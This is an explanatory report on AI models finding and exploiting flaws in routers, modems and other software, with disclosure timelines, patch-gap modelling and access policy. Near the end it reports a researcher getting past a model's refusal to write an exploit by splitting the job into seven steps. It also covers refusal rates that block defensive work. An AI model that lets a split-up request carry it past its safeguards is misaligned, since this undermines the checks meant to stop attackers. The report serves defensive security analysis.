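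Provos built an agent framework in which a coordinating agent decides what to do next and sends other agents to do it. The coordinator relies on a journal of what the others have tried and found, and never reads the code itself. The journal also lets each agent start with an empty context and catch up from the files. The agents first form a theory about a flaw by reading the code, then test it by running a small part of the program, so the whole system may be needed only for the final demonstration.

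Provos first targeted a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He had added the faulty code himself in 1998. Anthropic had presented the flaw's discovery as a leading achievement of Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it because the agent's environment could not start OpenBSD. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash. The flaw was already public, so this was a weak test of discovery, but he used the experience to improve the framework.

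The improved framework found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. With GLM 5.1, it found an eighteen-year-old flaw in one library and wrote a test that confirmed it. Provos then had to guide a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the flaw was. Opus 4.7 refused to write a complete exploit.

An investigation of a medium-sized project cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens but cost about as much as Sonnet. Provos does not report how many investigations found nothing, so the cost per flaw could be much higher.

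GLM's success matters for misuse because companies cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But Provos ran GLM on Z.AI's computers, and a smaller model he tried could not follow the workflow. He described running such a system entirely on an ordinary workstation as an aspiration. A criminal group could afford to rent or buy suitable hardware, but someone with only a laptop would still depend on a service run by someone else.

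An anonymous researcher called Bikini used an OpenAI model to find suspicious behaviour in software, then published unpatched flaws in 15 projects without warning the developers. Nine of the flaws had received official identifiers by the time of Risky Bulletin's report. Bikini similarly insisted that a top model was unnecessary with "decent human oversight and a good harness" (an agent framework). Bikini had checked the results and written the exploits by hand, so this too was the work of a skilled person.

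### A reporter with no coding experience

The best evidence about beginners comes from Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. Otto reports on cybersecurity but had no coding experience. In six hours, using two free models, he found, tested and reported a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours.

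One of the models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, suggested that Otto target WordPress add-ons, particularly those that manage files. Add-ons account for over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. Otto chose WPIDE, installed it on his laptop and searched its code for terms he did not understand. The flaw he found could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. The models count as assistants under the grades of autonomy used earlier, because Otto carried out the steps himself.

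He did not expect the flaw to become a major problem. His success shows that a person who could not have read the code without help can now find a real flaw in widely used software, but one case cannot show how often other beginners would find one.

| Person | Experience | Models | Result | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provos | Security specialist | Claude models and GLM 5.1 | New flaws or significant bugs in four projects | Built the framework and guided some of the testing |
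| Bikini | Skilled, identity unknown | An OpenAI model | Flaws in 15 projects | Checked the findings and wrote the exploits |
| Otto | No coding experience | Two free models | One flaw in a WordPress add-on | Followed the models' instructions |

### Obstacles with radio hardware

All three worked mainly on software with public source code, which they could run on an ordinary computer. Applying Forescout's sixfold cost ratio to compiled radio firmware would raise Provos's cost per investigation from $30–$150 to $180–$900. Many attackers could still afford that, so the price of the analysis is probably not the main obstacle.

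Testing is harder to arrange. Provos's framework discards theories it cannot confirm by running code, and his first attempt on OpenBSD stalled because the agent could not start the system. If no emulator supports a radio chip, an agent faces the same problem, and someone has to set up a test on the real device. Otto needed only his laptop, but a beginner testing phone modems would have to buy radio equipment and learn to use it without disrupting other people's phones.

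The upper layers of a cheap router are much closer to Otto's case. A beginner with a capable agent could plausibly find a simple mistake in the web pages of a router like the TOTOLINK T10, since testing them requires no special equipment. There is less reason to think a beginner could find a flaw like WPSplinter, because Kaiser relied on years of experience and neither Provos nor Otto tested anything comparable.

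People with little expertise are more likely to attack wireless devices with methods others have published. They can skip the discovery and most of the testing, and an agent can help them adapt a published exploit to another model, as Claude did for Forescout's industrial controller. Claude needed expert guidance and still ruined the controller. An attacker without that guidance could expect to ruin some devices too, and might give up before the exploit worked.

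## What happened after the flaws were reported

Security specialists use the term patch gap for the time between a flaw's discovery and the arrival of its fix on devices in use. AI has shortened the search for flaws, but companies still have to write and distribute the fixes, and they may have little reason to hurry. MediaTek had patched its 5G modem flaws by May 2026, but the gateways on which Kaiser demonstrated WPSplinter were still vulnerable the day before he presented it.

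### Ninety days of WPSplinter

Kaiser told everyone he contacted that he would publish 90 days after his first report, whether or not a fix was ready. His own timeline is the main record of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Kaiser reports the flaw in Broadcom's older chips |
| 27 July | He reports it in newer chips that run Linux |
| 28 July | Broadcom replies that a patch is available and that makers of affected devices should contact it |
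| 29 July | Broadcom refuses to register a CVE identifier or to show Kaiser the notice it sent to device makers |
| 29 July | Kaiser contacts Proximus, Orange Belgium, VOO and Belgium's national cybersecurity centre |
| 4 August | He opens a case with CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, which closes it the same day |
| 25 August | He has a follow-up call with a security analyst at Proximus |
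| 15 October | None of the affected Belgian devices has the patch |
| 16 October | He presents the flaw in Paris and publishes his account |

The internet providers had only 79 of the 90 days. Proximus asked for the full report on the day Kaiser first wrote. Orange Belgium's head of security began following him on LinkedIn in August, but Kaiser records no reply from the company.

Kaiser's timeline doesn't mention Askey, Sagemcom or any other device maker, although Broadcom had told him to approach them. Lazzaroni noticed that Orange France and SFR are missing too, so it is unclear whether either was warned before the talk. Kaiser may have contacted companies he did not list. But one person can hardly write to dozens of manufacturers and their customers, which is largely what CERT/CC exists to do.

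Kaiser said he did not know what the makers and providers had done with his warnings. Proximus could have been testing a fix in October without telling him. His record shows that the devices were unpatched, but not that everyone had ignored him.

### Broadcom's position

According to TechSpot, Broadcom referred Kaiser to device makers and declined to request a CVE because the old setup code was obsolete and no longer supported. Part of this is reasonable, since a chipmaker can't install firmware on a router that another company built, and suppliers eventually stop maintaining old code.

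Kaiser disputes that the 2018 patch solved the problem. He says it is incomplete on the newer chips and that no working fix ever existed for the older ones. Broadcom's recommended replacement, hostapd, runs on Linux, but the older chips run eCos. Makers of the newer devices could switch, but they would have to replace a central part of the Wi-Fi software and retest each model.

Security staff and scanning tools use CVE identifiers to match known flaws to the products they look after. CERT/CC closed Kaiser's case because Broadcom, which has the authority to assign identifiers for its own products, was unwilling to assign one. A company can thus decide whether its own mistake gets an entry in the catalogue that its customers check, although researchers can challenge a refusal through the CVE programme. Kaiser's timeline records no challenge. The Hacker News found no identifier for the flaw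 as of 19 October.

Kaiser believes this silence is probably why so many makers never patched. Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site, instead blamed router makers and providers for failing to update. The notice that Broadcom sent through its customer portal could help settle the argument, but Broadcom would not let Kaiser see it. The makers have little excuse if it described a serious security flaw, but they had no particular reason to rebuild old products if it only recommended newer software.

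An older flaw in Wi-Fi Protected Setup suggests that publicity alone would not have been enough to get the flaws fixed. Pixie Dust, public since 2014, lets someone in radio range recover the PIN that some routers use for setup. Help Net Security's *Many networking devices are still vulnerable to pixie dust attack* reports that the firmware-security company NetRise examined 24 networking products from six makers. Only four had ever received a fix, and those fixes took about nine years. Of the other 20, 13 were still under support, so their makers could have fixed them. NetRise chose products known to include the setup feature, and half came from TP-Link, so the result is not a failure rate for all routers.

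### Which routers have a fix

Some routers in France already appeared to be fixed when Kaiser published. *Faille WiFi WPS Bbox* (Stéphane, 2026) reports that his passive survey of Wi-Fi networks in Paris identified the Livebox 5 and Box Plus as unpatched, while Bouygues Telecom's Bbox WiFi 7 and several Orange products appeared to have corrected code. The survey covered only one Bouygues model and no gateways from the provider Free. Models also come in several variants, so one observation can't show whether all of a provider's routers are patched.

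The fixed products are mostly recent, so their makers may have used Broadcom's replacement code from the start instead of repairing anything after July. But Orange launched the Livebox 5 in 2019, a year after Broadcom says it replaced the code. The old software was apparently still going into new products, which makes it harder to treat WPSplinter as a problem only of old equipment.

The October coverage contains no sign that a provider had released a fix in response to Kaiser's report. On 26 October, Amir still described a fix that had never reached the routers. Bouygues had not commented by 18 October, according to Stéphane. No one had reported an attack using the flaw, although such attacks could go unnoticed, for the reasons given in the previous section.

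Owners can do little in the meantime. Changing the Wi-Fi password does not help. Turning off Wi-Fi Protected Setup is sensible, but may leave the vulnerable code running. NetRise found the same problem with the Pixie Dust attack, where some products' firmware remained exploitable even though their settings hid or disabled the feature. TechSpot suggests turning off the gateway's Wi-Fi and connecting a separate, up-to-date router. This removes the exposure, but costs money and takes some knowledge.

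Kaiser also published rules for recognising the code in firmware and a script that checks whether a nearby access point looks vulnerable. Both help providers find affected devices, though a patched device can still match the rules. An attacker could use the script to choose targets, but providers and owners had no official list of affected equipment to use instead.

### The 5G modem disclosures

The reports from ConSeT, which tested modems by breaking rules in the 5G standard, got a better response. MediaTek released patches for its three flaws, Page reports, while Qualcomm had confirmed several findings but not finished its review by May 2026. The researchers received $16,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for responsibly reported flaws. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, formally acknowledged their disclosure.

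The bounties average about $2,300 for each of the seven phone flaws. That is little for months of work by a university team, but it gives researchers some reason to report a flaw to the maker. Kaiser's account mentions no payment from Broadcom.

Hongxin Hu, who leads the project, said "manufacturers were able to patch the vulnerabilities before they could be misused". This overstates Qualcomm's progress, because its review was unfinished. MediaTek's patches protect a phone only after its manufacturer includes them in an update and the owner installs it. Page does not report how many of the 542 affected models had received such an update. The disclosures are good evidence that chipmakers respond to AI-assisted findings, but weaker evidence that phones are now safe.

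Developers had fixed only four of the 29 crash points in OpenAirInterface, the open-source modem, and were working on others. Anyone can contribute a fix to open-source code, but someone still has to write and test it. The delay matters less to the public here because the software is mainly a research platform.

The MediaTek and Qualcomm flaws were in current products, and phone makers routinely receive fixes from both companies. Google's regular Android security bulletins, for example, have sections on both companies' components. Home gateways have no shared bulletin as prominent. The ConSeT team also reported its findings to the companies that maintained the faulty code, whereas the company Kaiser dealt with considered its code retired.

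### From the chipmaker to the owner

A fix for radio code usually has to pass through several companies. The chipmaker corrects the software package it supplies with the chip. The device maker then adds the correction to its own firmware, which may use an older version of the package that has been modified for years. It must repeat this for each model and check that the radio still works and complies with regulations.

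Internet providers run their own tests on updates for the devices they supply. A bad update could cut off thousands of customers, often including their telephone service, so providers tend to release updates gradually. They can then install a fix on hundreds of thousands of gateways without customers having to do anything. Someone who bought a router in a shop may have to find and install the update themselves, unless the device updates automatically.

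Each company has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. If the chipmaker, device maker and provider each need two months, customers wait six months even though no company was especially slow. A company that never hears of the flaw, or no longer sells the product, can stop the fix from reaching customers at all.

Reporting a flaw to the same chipmaker can lead to a fix. Black Duck found that it could knock an ASUS router's 5 GHz network offline and reported the problem to ASUS's security team. In the discussions that followed, the fault was traced to Broadcom's chipset software, and Broadcom supplied a patch. Broadcom may have responded differently this time because the request came from a device maker with current products. Devices from other brands that use the same software may also be affected, and their owners depend on the manufacturers to pass on the patch.

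| Disclosure | Response from the code's supplier | Evidence about devices in use |
|---|---|---|
| WPSplinter, older chips | No working fix, according to Kaiser | Replacement is the practical option |
| WPSplinter, newer chips | Incomplete patch in 2018, then different software | Some French models fixed, others not |
| ConSeT, MediaTek modems | Patches for three flaws | No published count of updated phones |
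| ConSeT, Qualcomm modems | Several findings confirmed, others under review | No published count of updated phones |
| Black Duck's ASUS finding | Patch from Broadcom | No published count of updated routers |

Researchers and chipmakers record when they report a flaw and when a patch appears, but they rarely measure how many devices install the patch. A fair test of whether AI discovery protects people would need that number. Providers could supply it for their gateways, since they normally know which firmware version those run.

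### A flaw in server firmware

Computers outside the wireless industry have a similar patch gap. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed an 18-year-old flaw in server firmware, presumably the UEFI flaw described earlier.

Computer makers commonly build this firmware on shared code, which they often get through a specialist supplier, and adapt it to each model. A fix to the shared code therefore leads to many separate updates, each of which needs testing.

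The organisation that runs the servers then has to install the update, which normally requires a restart. A hospital or bank can't restart all its machines at once, and a failed firmware update can leave a server unable to start. Administrators therefore test the update on a few machines first, then install it on the rest in planned batches. This can easily take months, even if every company acts promptly.

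Data centres generally have staff, an inventory of their machines and support contracts with the makers, while most households have none of these. If server firmware takes months to update, home routers that depend on their owners for updates will probably take longer.

### Products without support

WPSplinter will probably remain on the older eCos gateways until they are thrown away. Kaiser calls it a "forever day" on these devices, a play on "zero-day", the usual term for a flaw that has no patch yet. Forescout had the same problem in its study of network software, because some of the flaws its AI system found were in discontinued devices with no maker left to fix them.

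Device makers stop support because old models bring in no further revenue, while each update requires equipment to test it on and engineers who remember the code. The chipmaker may have stopped maintaining its part even earlier. A router can keep working for years after that, and its owner cannot tell from its performance that it has become unsafe.

Firmware written by volunteers is seldom practical on a provider's gateway. The gateway may accept only firmware signed by its maker, which keeps intruders from installing altered firmware but can also keep owners from installing a safer version. Volunteers would also need a working driver for the Wi-Fi chip, and Broadcom publishes little of the information needed to write one.

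The remaining option is to replace the devices. Providers often own the gateways they supply, so they can send new ones without charging customers. Nobody knows how many devices would need replacing worldwide. TechSpot extrapolated its estimate, in the low hundreds of millions, from Kaiser's list of models, not from a count of devices in use.

### Makers' duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will make several of these practices legal duties. It covers products with digital elements, including routers, phones and components sold separately, such as chips. A company that markets a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if it hired another company to make it. Providers that put their brand on a gateway may therefore have the main duties themselves.

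The reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

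Article 14 of the act covers products already on the market, including old gateways. But it applies to a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Kaiser's demonstrations do not meet that definition, so WPSplinter by itself triggers no duty to report as long as nobody detects a real attack.

Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

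- check the third-party components they build in, and tell a component's maker if they find a vulnerability in it
- keep a list of the software components in each product
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge, with limited exceptions for custom-made business products
- have a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports
- publish information about a vulnerability once an update is available, although they may delay this in justified cases so that users can install the update first

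The last duty addresses the kind of quiet fix that Broadcom issued in 2018. If device makers and providers can read what an update repairs, they can judge how urgently they need it. The list of components would help a device maker find which of its products contain an old Broadcom package, though the act does not require the maker to publish the list.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The act's preamble lists routers and modems among products that often last longer and should be supported for longer. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

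These rules would have limited effect on the gateways in Kaiser's study. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 fall under the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Even for new products, the duty to fix flaws ends with the support period. The act should still reduce the number of future routers that ship with abandoned code.

Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected consumer products to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it does not set the length of that period.

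### How long researchers should wait

Kaiser chose a 90-day deadline as a compromise. He wrote that a shorter one would have been unfair to the providers, even though the large number of flaws found by AI "should really push us towards shorter disclosure timeline". He refused a longer one because makers and providers had abused extensions before, and had then deployed only a partial fix after nine months or more.

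The case for shorter deadlines depends largely on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Broadcom had already heard about WPSplinter from other outsiders. More than one party also knew about the UEFI flaw and most of the modem crashes that 5UGUE caused. If agents make such overlaps more common, a researcher's silence protects users less, because an attacker may also know about the flaw. An early warning lets users disconnect or replace a device while they wait for a fix.

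Supporters of longer deadlines can cite the number of companies involved. In 2023 Quarkslab reported nine flaws in widely shared UEFI network code and waited more than five months to publish, because suppliers needed more time than the planned 90 days. Rushed fixes can also be faulty, and an incomplete patch may lead people to think the problem is solved. If researchers publish the details before a fix exists, attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves can start using it.

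AI also adds to the makers' workload. A maker that receives many AI-generated reports at once faces many deadlines at once and has to spend time on false reports. Researchers can reduce this work by confirming each flaw before they report it.

Faster discovery alone shortens only part of the total delay. If a flaw takes three months to find and nine months to fix on customers' devices, the process will still take more than nine months even if an agent finds the flaw in a week. Agents may also help makers write and test patches, which would make shorter deadlines fairer, but they can't make a provider approve an update or replace a gateway.

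Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists before they publish its technical details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. In July 2025 it began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, without describing the flaw, so that companies further down the supply chain would know a fix was coming. Such a notice about WPSplinter could have prompted other providers to question Broadcom in July.

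A brief notice is riskier now that agents can search the named product for the flaw. A skilled attacker who knew that Broadcom's setup code had a flaw might have found it about as quickly as Kaiser did. Most people lack Kaiser's experience, so withholding the details still provides some protection, but probably for less time than it used to.

A longer deadline is hardest to defend when no fix is coming. For the older gateways, extra time would help only if the provider used it to replace them. If a provider had to replace 500,000 devices, Kaiser's estimate for VOO's older equipment, and managed 5,000 a week, the work would take nearly two years. Customers who knew about the flaw could protect themselves much sooner.

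## Models and arguments for weighing misuse against defence

AI makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Which side benefits more depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how quickly fixes reach devices.

### The case for defenders

Device makers hold the source code, which is easier to analyse than compiled firmware, and they can fix the flaws they find before a product goes on sale. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, suggests that developers should run language-model checks automatically as their code changes. In his view, finding possible flaws is no longer the hard part, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models and both must then work out which findings are real. A device maker should be better at this than an attacker, since it knows how the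 device is meant to behave and already owns the test equipment.

A maker can also write one fix for every customer, whereas an attacker has to break into each device separately. OpenAI demonstrated this on a large scale in November 2026. In a single run, its security model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and drafted a patch for each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many routers run Linux, so their owners could benefit, but only if the makers put the corrected kernel into the routers' firmware.

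How much a fix helps also depends on how many similar flaws remain. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts a debate that began in 2005, when Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching flaws does little good in the long run. If a program has thousands of flaws, an attacker who loses one can look for another. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) points out that searchers can eventually find all the flaws if nobody adds new ones. An abandoned router meets this condition because its code no longer changes, but that also means the flaws searchers find go unfixed.

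Defenders also hope that AI will examine code that almost nobody has looked at. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI is launching a 'binary scanning service'* that analysing compiled code could let companies find unknown flaws in a vast range of existing products. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, is less optimistic. He warned in The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that AI can find flaws in closed-source products but can't help outsiders fix them, which is the situation Kaiser was in with WPSplinter.

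### The case for attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) sets out the argument that attackers need only one serious flaw, while defenders would have to find and fix all of them to be safe. It also gives a common reply, that most attacks take several steps and each one gives defenders a chance to notice. The reply is more convincing for a company that monitors its network than for a household with a router vulnerable to WPSplinter.

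AI also gives defenders more false vulnerability reports to check. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible one in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. Its authors think defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run, but that attackers may learn to manipulate the defenders' agents.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Eylam Milner, a co-founder of the security company Echo, expects the gap between finding flaws and fixing them to keep growing. Unsupported routers are the extreme case, because attackers can keep searching their firmware with better models every year.

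Fixes can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Jeff Kaufman describes a case from May 2026 in which Hyunwoo Kim published a fix for a serious Linux flaw without mentioning why it mattered, which is normal practice. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its purpose and made the flaw public. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* instead attributes the early disclosure to parallel discovery. It can be hard to tell whether a second person found a flaw independently or learned of it from the fix.

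Even a rough description of a flaw may be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose agents found a flaw this way. He could have exploited it well before the patch came out.

Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that it matters more that everyone patches at the same time now that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. Programs that update themselves come close to this. But router makers often publish new firmware long before most owners install it, and in the meantime anyone can compare it with the old version to look for the flaws it fixes.

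### A model of the patch gap

A simple calculation shows how attackers' search speed and defenders' patching speed interact. The rates here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that attackers independently find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* times per year, and that the patch gap lasts *L* years. If discovery is equally likely on every day of the gap, the chance that attackers find the flaw before devices have the fix is

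1 − exp(−*aL*)

where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 0.1, attackers would need ten years on average to find the flaw. Suppose AI multiplies this rate by ten.

| Attackers' rate per year | Patch gap | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time | Average time they can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 months | 2.5% | 1 day |
| 1 (with AI) | 3 months | 22% | 11 days |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 39% | 1.1 years |
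| 1 (with AI) | 5 years | 99% | 4 years |

The averages in the last column include the cases in which attackers never find the flaw.

A maker that normally takes three months would have to get its fix onto devices in about nine days to bring the chance of attackers finding the flaw back down to 2.5%. With a gap of five years, that chance is 99%. Halving the gap lowers the chance only to 92%, but it cuts the average time for which attackers can use the flaw from four years to 1.6, so faster patching is still worthwhile when it comes too late to keep the flaw from attackers.

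The model starts when a defender finds the flaw, so it leaves out AI's main benefit to defenders, which is helping them find it sooner. A fuller model could start with neither side knowing about the flaw, each finding it at a rate of 0.1 per year, and devices getting a fix three months after defenders find it. Attackers then have a 51% chance of finding the flaw before devices have the fix. If AI makes both sides search ten times faster, this rises to 61%. If only defenders search faster, it falls to 11%, and if only attackers do, it rises to 93%. If both sides search ten times faster and patching is also ten times faster, the chance is again 51%, because every step has sped up equally.

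More elaborate models give similar results. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) concludes that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI sped up patching, but defenders still discovered flaws too slowly and the number of exploits grew without limit. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds many more open flaws when AI helps only attackers than when it makes both sides four times faster.

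Another questionable assumption is that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose one flaw in ten is easy, with a rate of 1 per year, and attackers never find the other nine. The average rate is still 0.1, but with a gap of five years, attackers find only about 10% of the flaws instead of 39%. Making attackers ten times faster changes almost nothing, because they were already finding nearly all the easy flaws. This is reassuring only if AI speeds up the search for easy flaws alone. AI seems to be making some of the hard ones easier to find too, since Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old.

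AI discovery could also lengthen the patch gap. If a maker can fix 20 flaws a year but receives reports of 40, it has a backlog of 40 after two years, and the next flaw reported would wait another two years for a fix. Faghani simulated a similar problem in a network of 260 connected systems. With AI making discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity reduced the spread of break-ins more than weakening the connections between systems by 60%, and doing both worked best. However, the paper's abstract suggests that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, the type simulated here. The simulation represents a company's computers and uses invented values, so it supports the general point about backlogs but provides no estimates for router makers.

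Publishing the fix can reverse the result. Suppose a router has five years of use left, and attackers have a 39% chance of finding a flaw in that time. The maker releases a fix that takes a year to reach every router, but attackers need only about a month to work out the flaw from it. They are then almost certain to have the flaw while many routers are still vulnerable. If the maker had kept the flaw secret, there would have been a 61% chance that attackers didn't find it in those five years. This is the best argument for secrecy, but AI weakens it. At the faster rate of discovery, attackers would very probably have found the flaw anyway, and the fix at least limits the danger to a year.

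### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can estimate the rate of independent discovery from duplicate reports. Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger set of browser flaws of every severity. Its data end in September 2022, before language models could have had much influence.

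| Study | Software | Flaws reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2 of 57 |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, the basis of Chrome | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox | 9.3% |

The figures from Atefi and colleagues are for the versions of Chromium that ordinary people use. Developers took 81 days on average to fix a flaw in those versions, so 8.6% corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.4 per year. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers and found that other people publicly disclosed 5.76% of them within a year, a rate of about 0.06. The invented rate of 0.1 lies between these two, although neither study measured how often attackers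 find flaws. Nearly 1,300 outsiders had reported flaws in the stable version of Chromium, and far fewer people are likely to study any one router.

In both browser studies, duplicates clustered soon after the first report. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% arrived within a month. The model's constant rate therefore probably understates the risk in the first few weeks and overstates how much each later year adds. Duplicate reports also leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, including attackers.

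AI seems to have made duplicate reports of vulnerabilities more common, at least in popular open-source software. Bagnall wrote in May 2026 that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. The Register quotes a security specialist who put the figure for Linux at about 30%. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within days, before developers could merge a fix. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Torvalds, who blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". A third of the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI's model found were already being discussed publicly, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

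OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that one company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and that the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on disclosure, expects many more such cases as people use AI to check the same basic software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in dnsmasq, a network program common in home routers, OpenAI's tool flagged code matching four of six flaws that later received CVE identifiers.

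Echo's study suggests the opposite. Its researchers gave three models the same code from three open-source projects and the same agent framework. Checking left 121 distinct issues. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by just one.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The 17% overlap among Echo's three models is higher than most of the older figures. The models may also differ less than the study implies, since Mjolnir's repeated scans showed that a single model can find different flaws each time it runs. In addition, many people search Linux for flaws, whereas Echo used only three models. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, any two searches will rarely both find it, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 searches will.

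For wireless devices, the rate at which different people find the same flaw depends largely on how many search the same code. Broadcom's setup code was in products from dozens of companies, so people studying quite different routers could all find the same flaw. The rate could therefore be higher than it would seem from the few people who may examine a particular gateway.

### Giving defenders a head start

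The balance between attack and defence depends partly on who gets access to the best models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because even people without expertise could use it to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. It gave the model to only about 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing information about security. Anthropic expected another company to release a comparable model in six to 18 months, but OpenAI was already close by early May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI restricted that model too, so defenders may have kept their lead over attackers even after OpenAI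 caught up with Anthropic.

In the patch-gap model, the benefit of such a lead depends on how quickly makers fix flaws. Suppose defenders have the better AI for six months, during which attackers keep searching at the old rate of 0.1 a year. If a maker fixes a flaw in three months, the chance that attackers find it before then stays at 2.5% instead of rising to 22%. If the fix takes five years, the lead only reduces the chance from 99.3% to 98.9%. Early access is therefore valuable for browsers and cloud services, which can update quickly, but does almost nothing for neglected routers.

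Vetted access can still lead to the discovery of router flaws. Rockweew (2026) reports in *OpenAI fecha parceria com instituto polonês de segurança e encontra 6 falhas* that the incident-response team at the Polish research institute NASK used OpenAI's AI to find six vulnerabilities in routers, under an agreement with the company. A national team is well placed to press router makers for fixes.

### Refusals and independent researchers

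*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes OpenAI's two levels of approved security work. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, which refuse less often. OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack.

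| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

For this kind of work, Daybreak Blue is hardly better than an ordinary account, because the model itself still refuses. A researcher who wants to prove that a router flaw is serious would probably need Daybreak Red. The test measured only whether the models responded, so it shows how much access level matters but not how useful the answers were.

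OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. This is likely to affect independent wireless researchers more than most, because makers may ignore a report without a working demonstration. Niels Provos wrote for APNIC that he had this problem when he tried to establish how serious the eighteen-year-old flaw he was investigating was. After the model refused to write an exploit, he divided the job into seven steps, and it completed two before refusing again. The second step happened to provide enough evidence for a high severity rating, but another researcher might have had to submit a weaker report.

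Both individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak, but their work must be authorised. A company testing its own product can easily show authorisation. It is less clear what someone in Kaiser's position should show, since the gateway may belong to an internet provider and the code to a chipmaker that doesn't want outsiders examining it. The law allows some research without the maker's consent, so an access programme that required consent would be stricter than the law and would exclude the researchers most likely to embarrass a maker.

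There are good reasons for some control. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and requires individual users to have hardware security keys, which make stolen accounts harder to use. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would, such as someone testing an exploit against many strangers' routers. Monitoring also interferes less with honest research than refusing every request for an exploit, although researchers have to trust the AI company with details of unpatched flaws.

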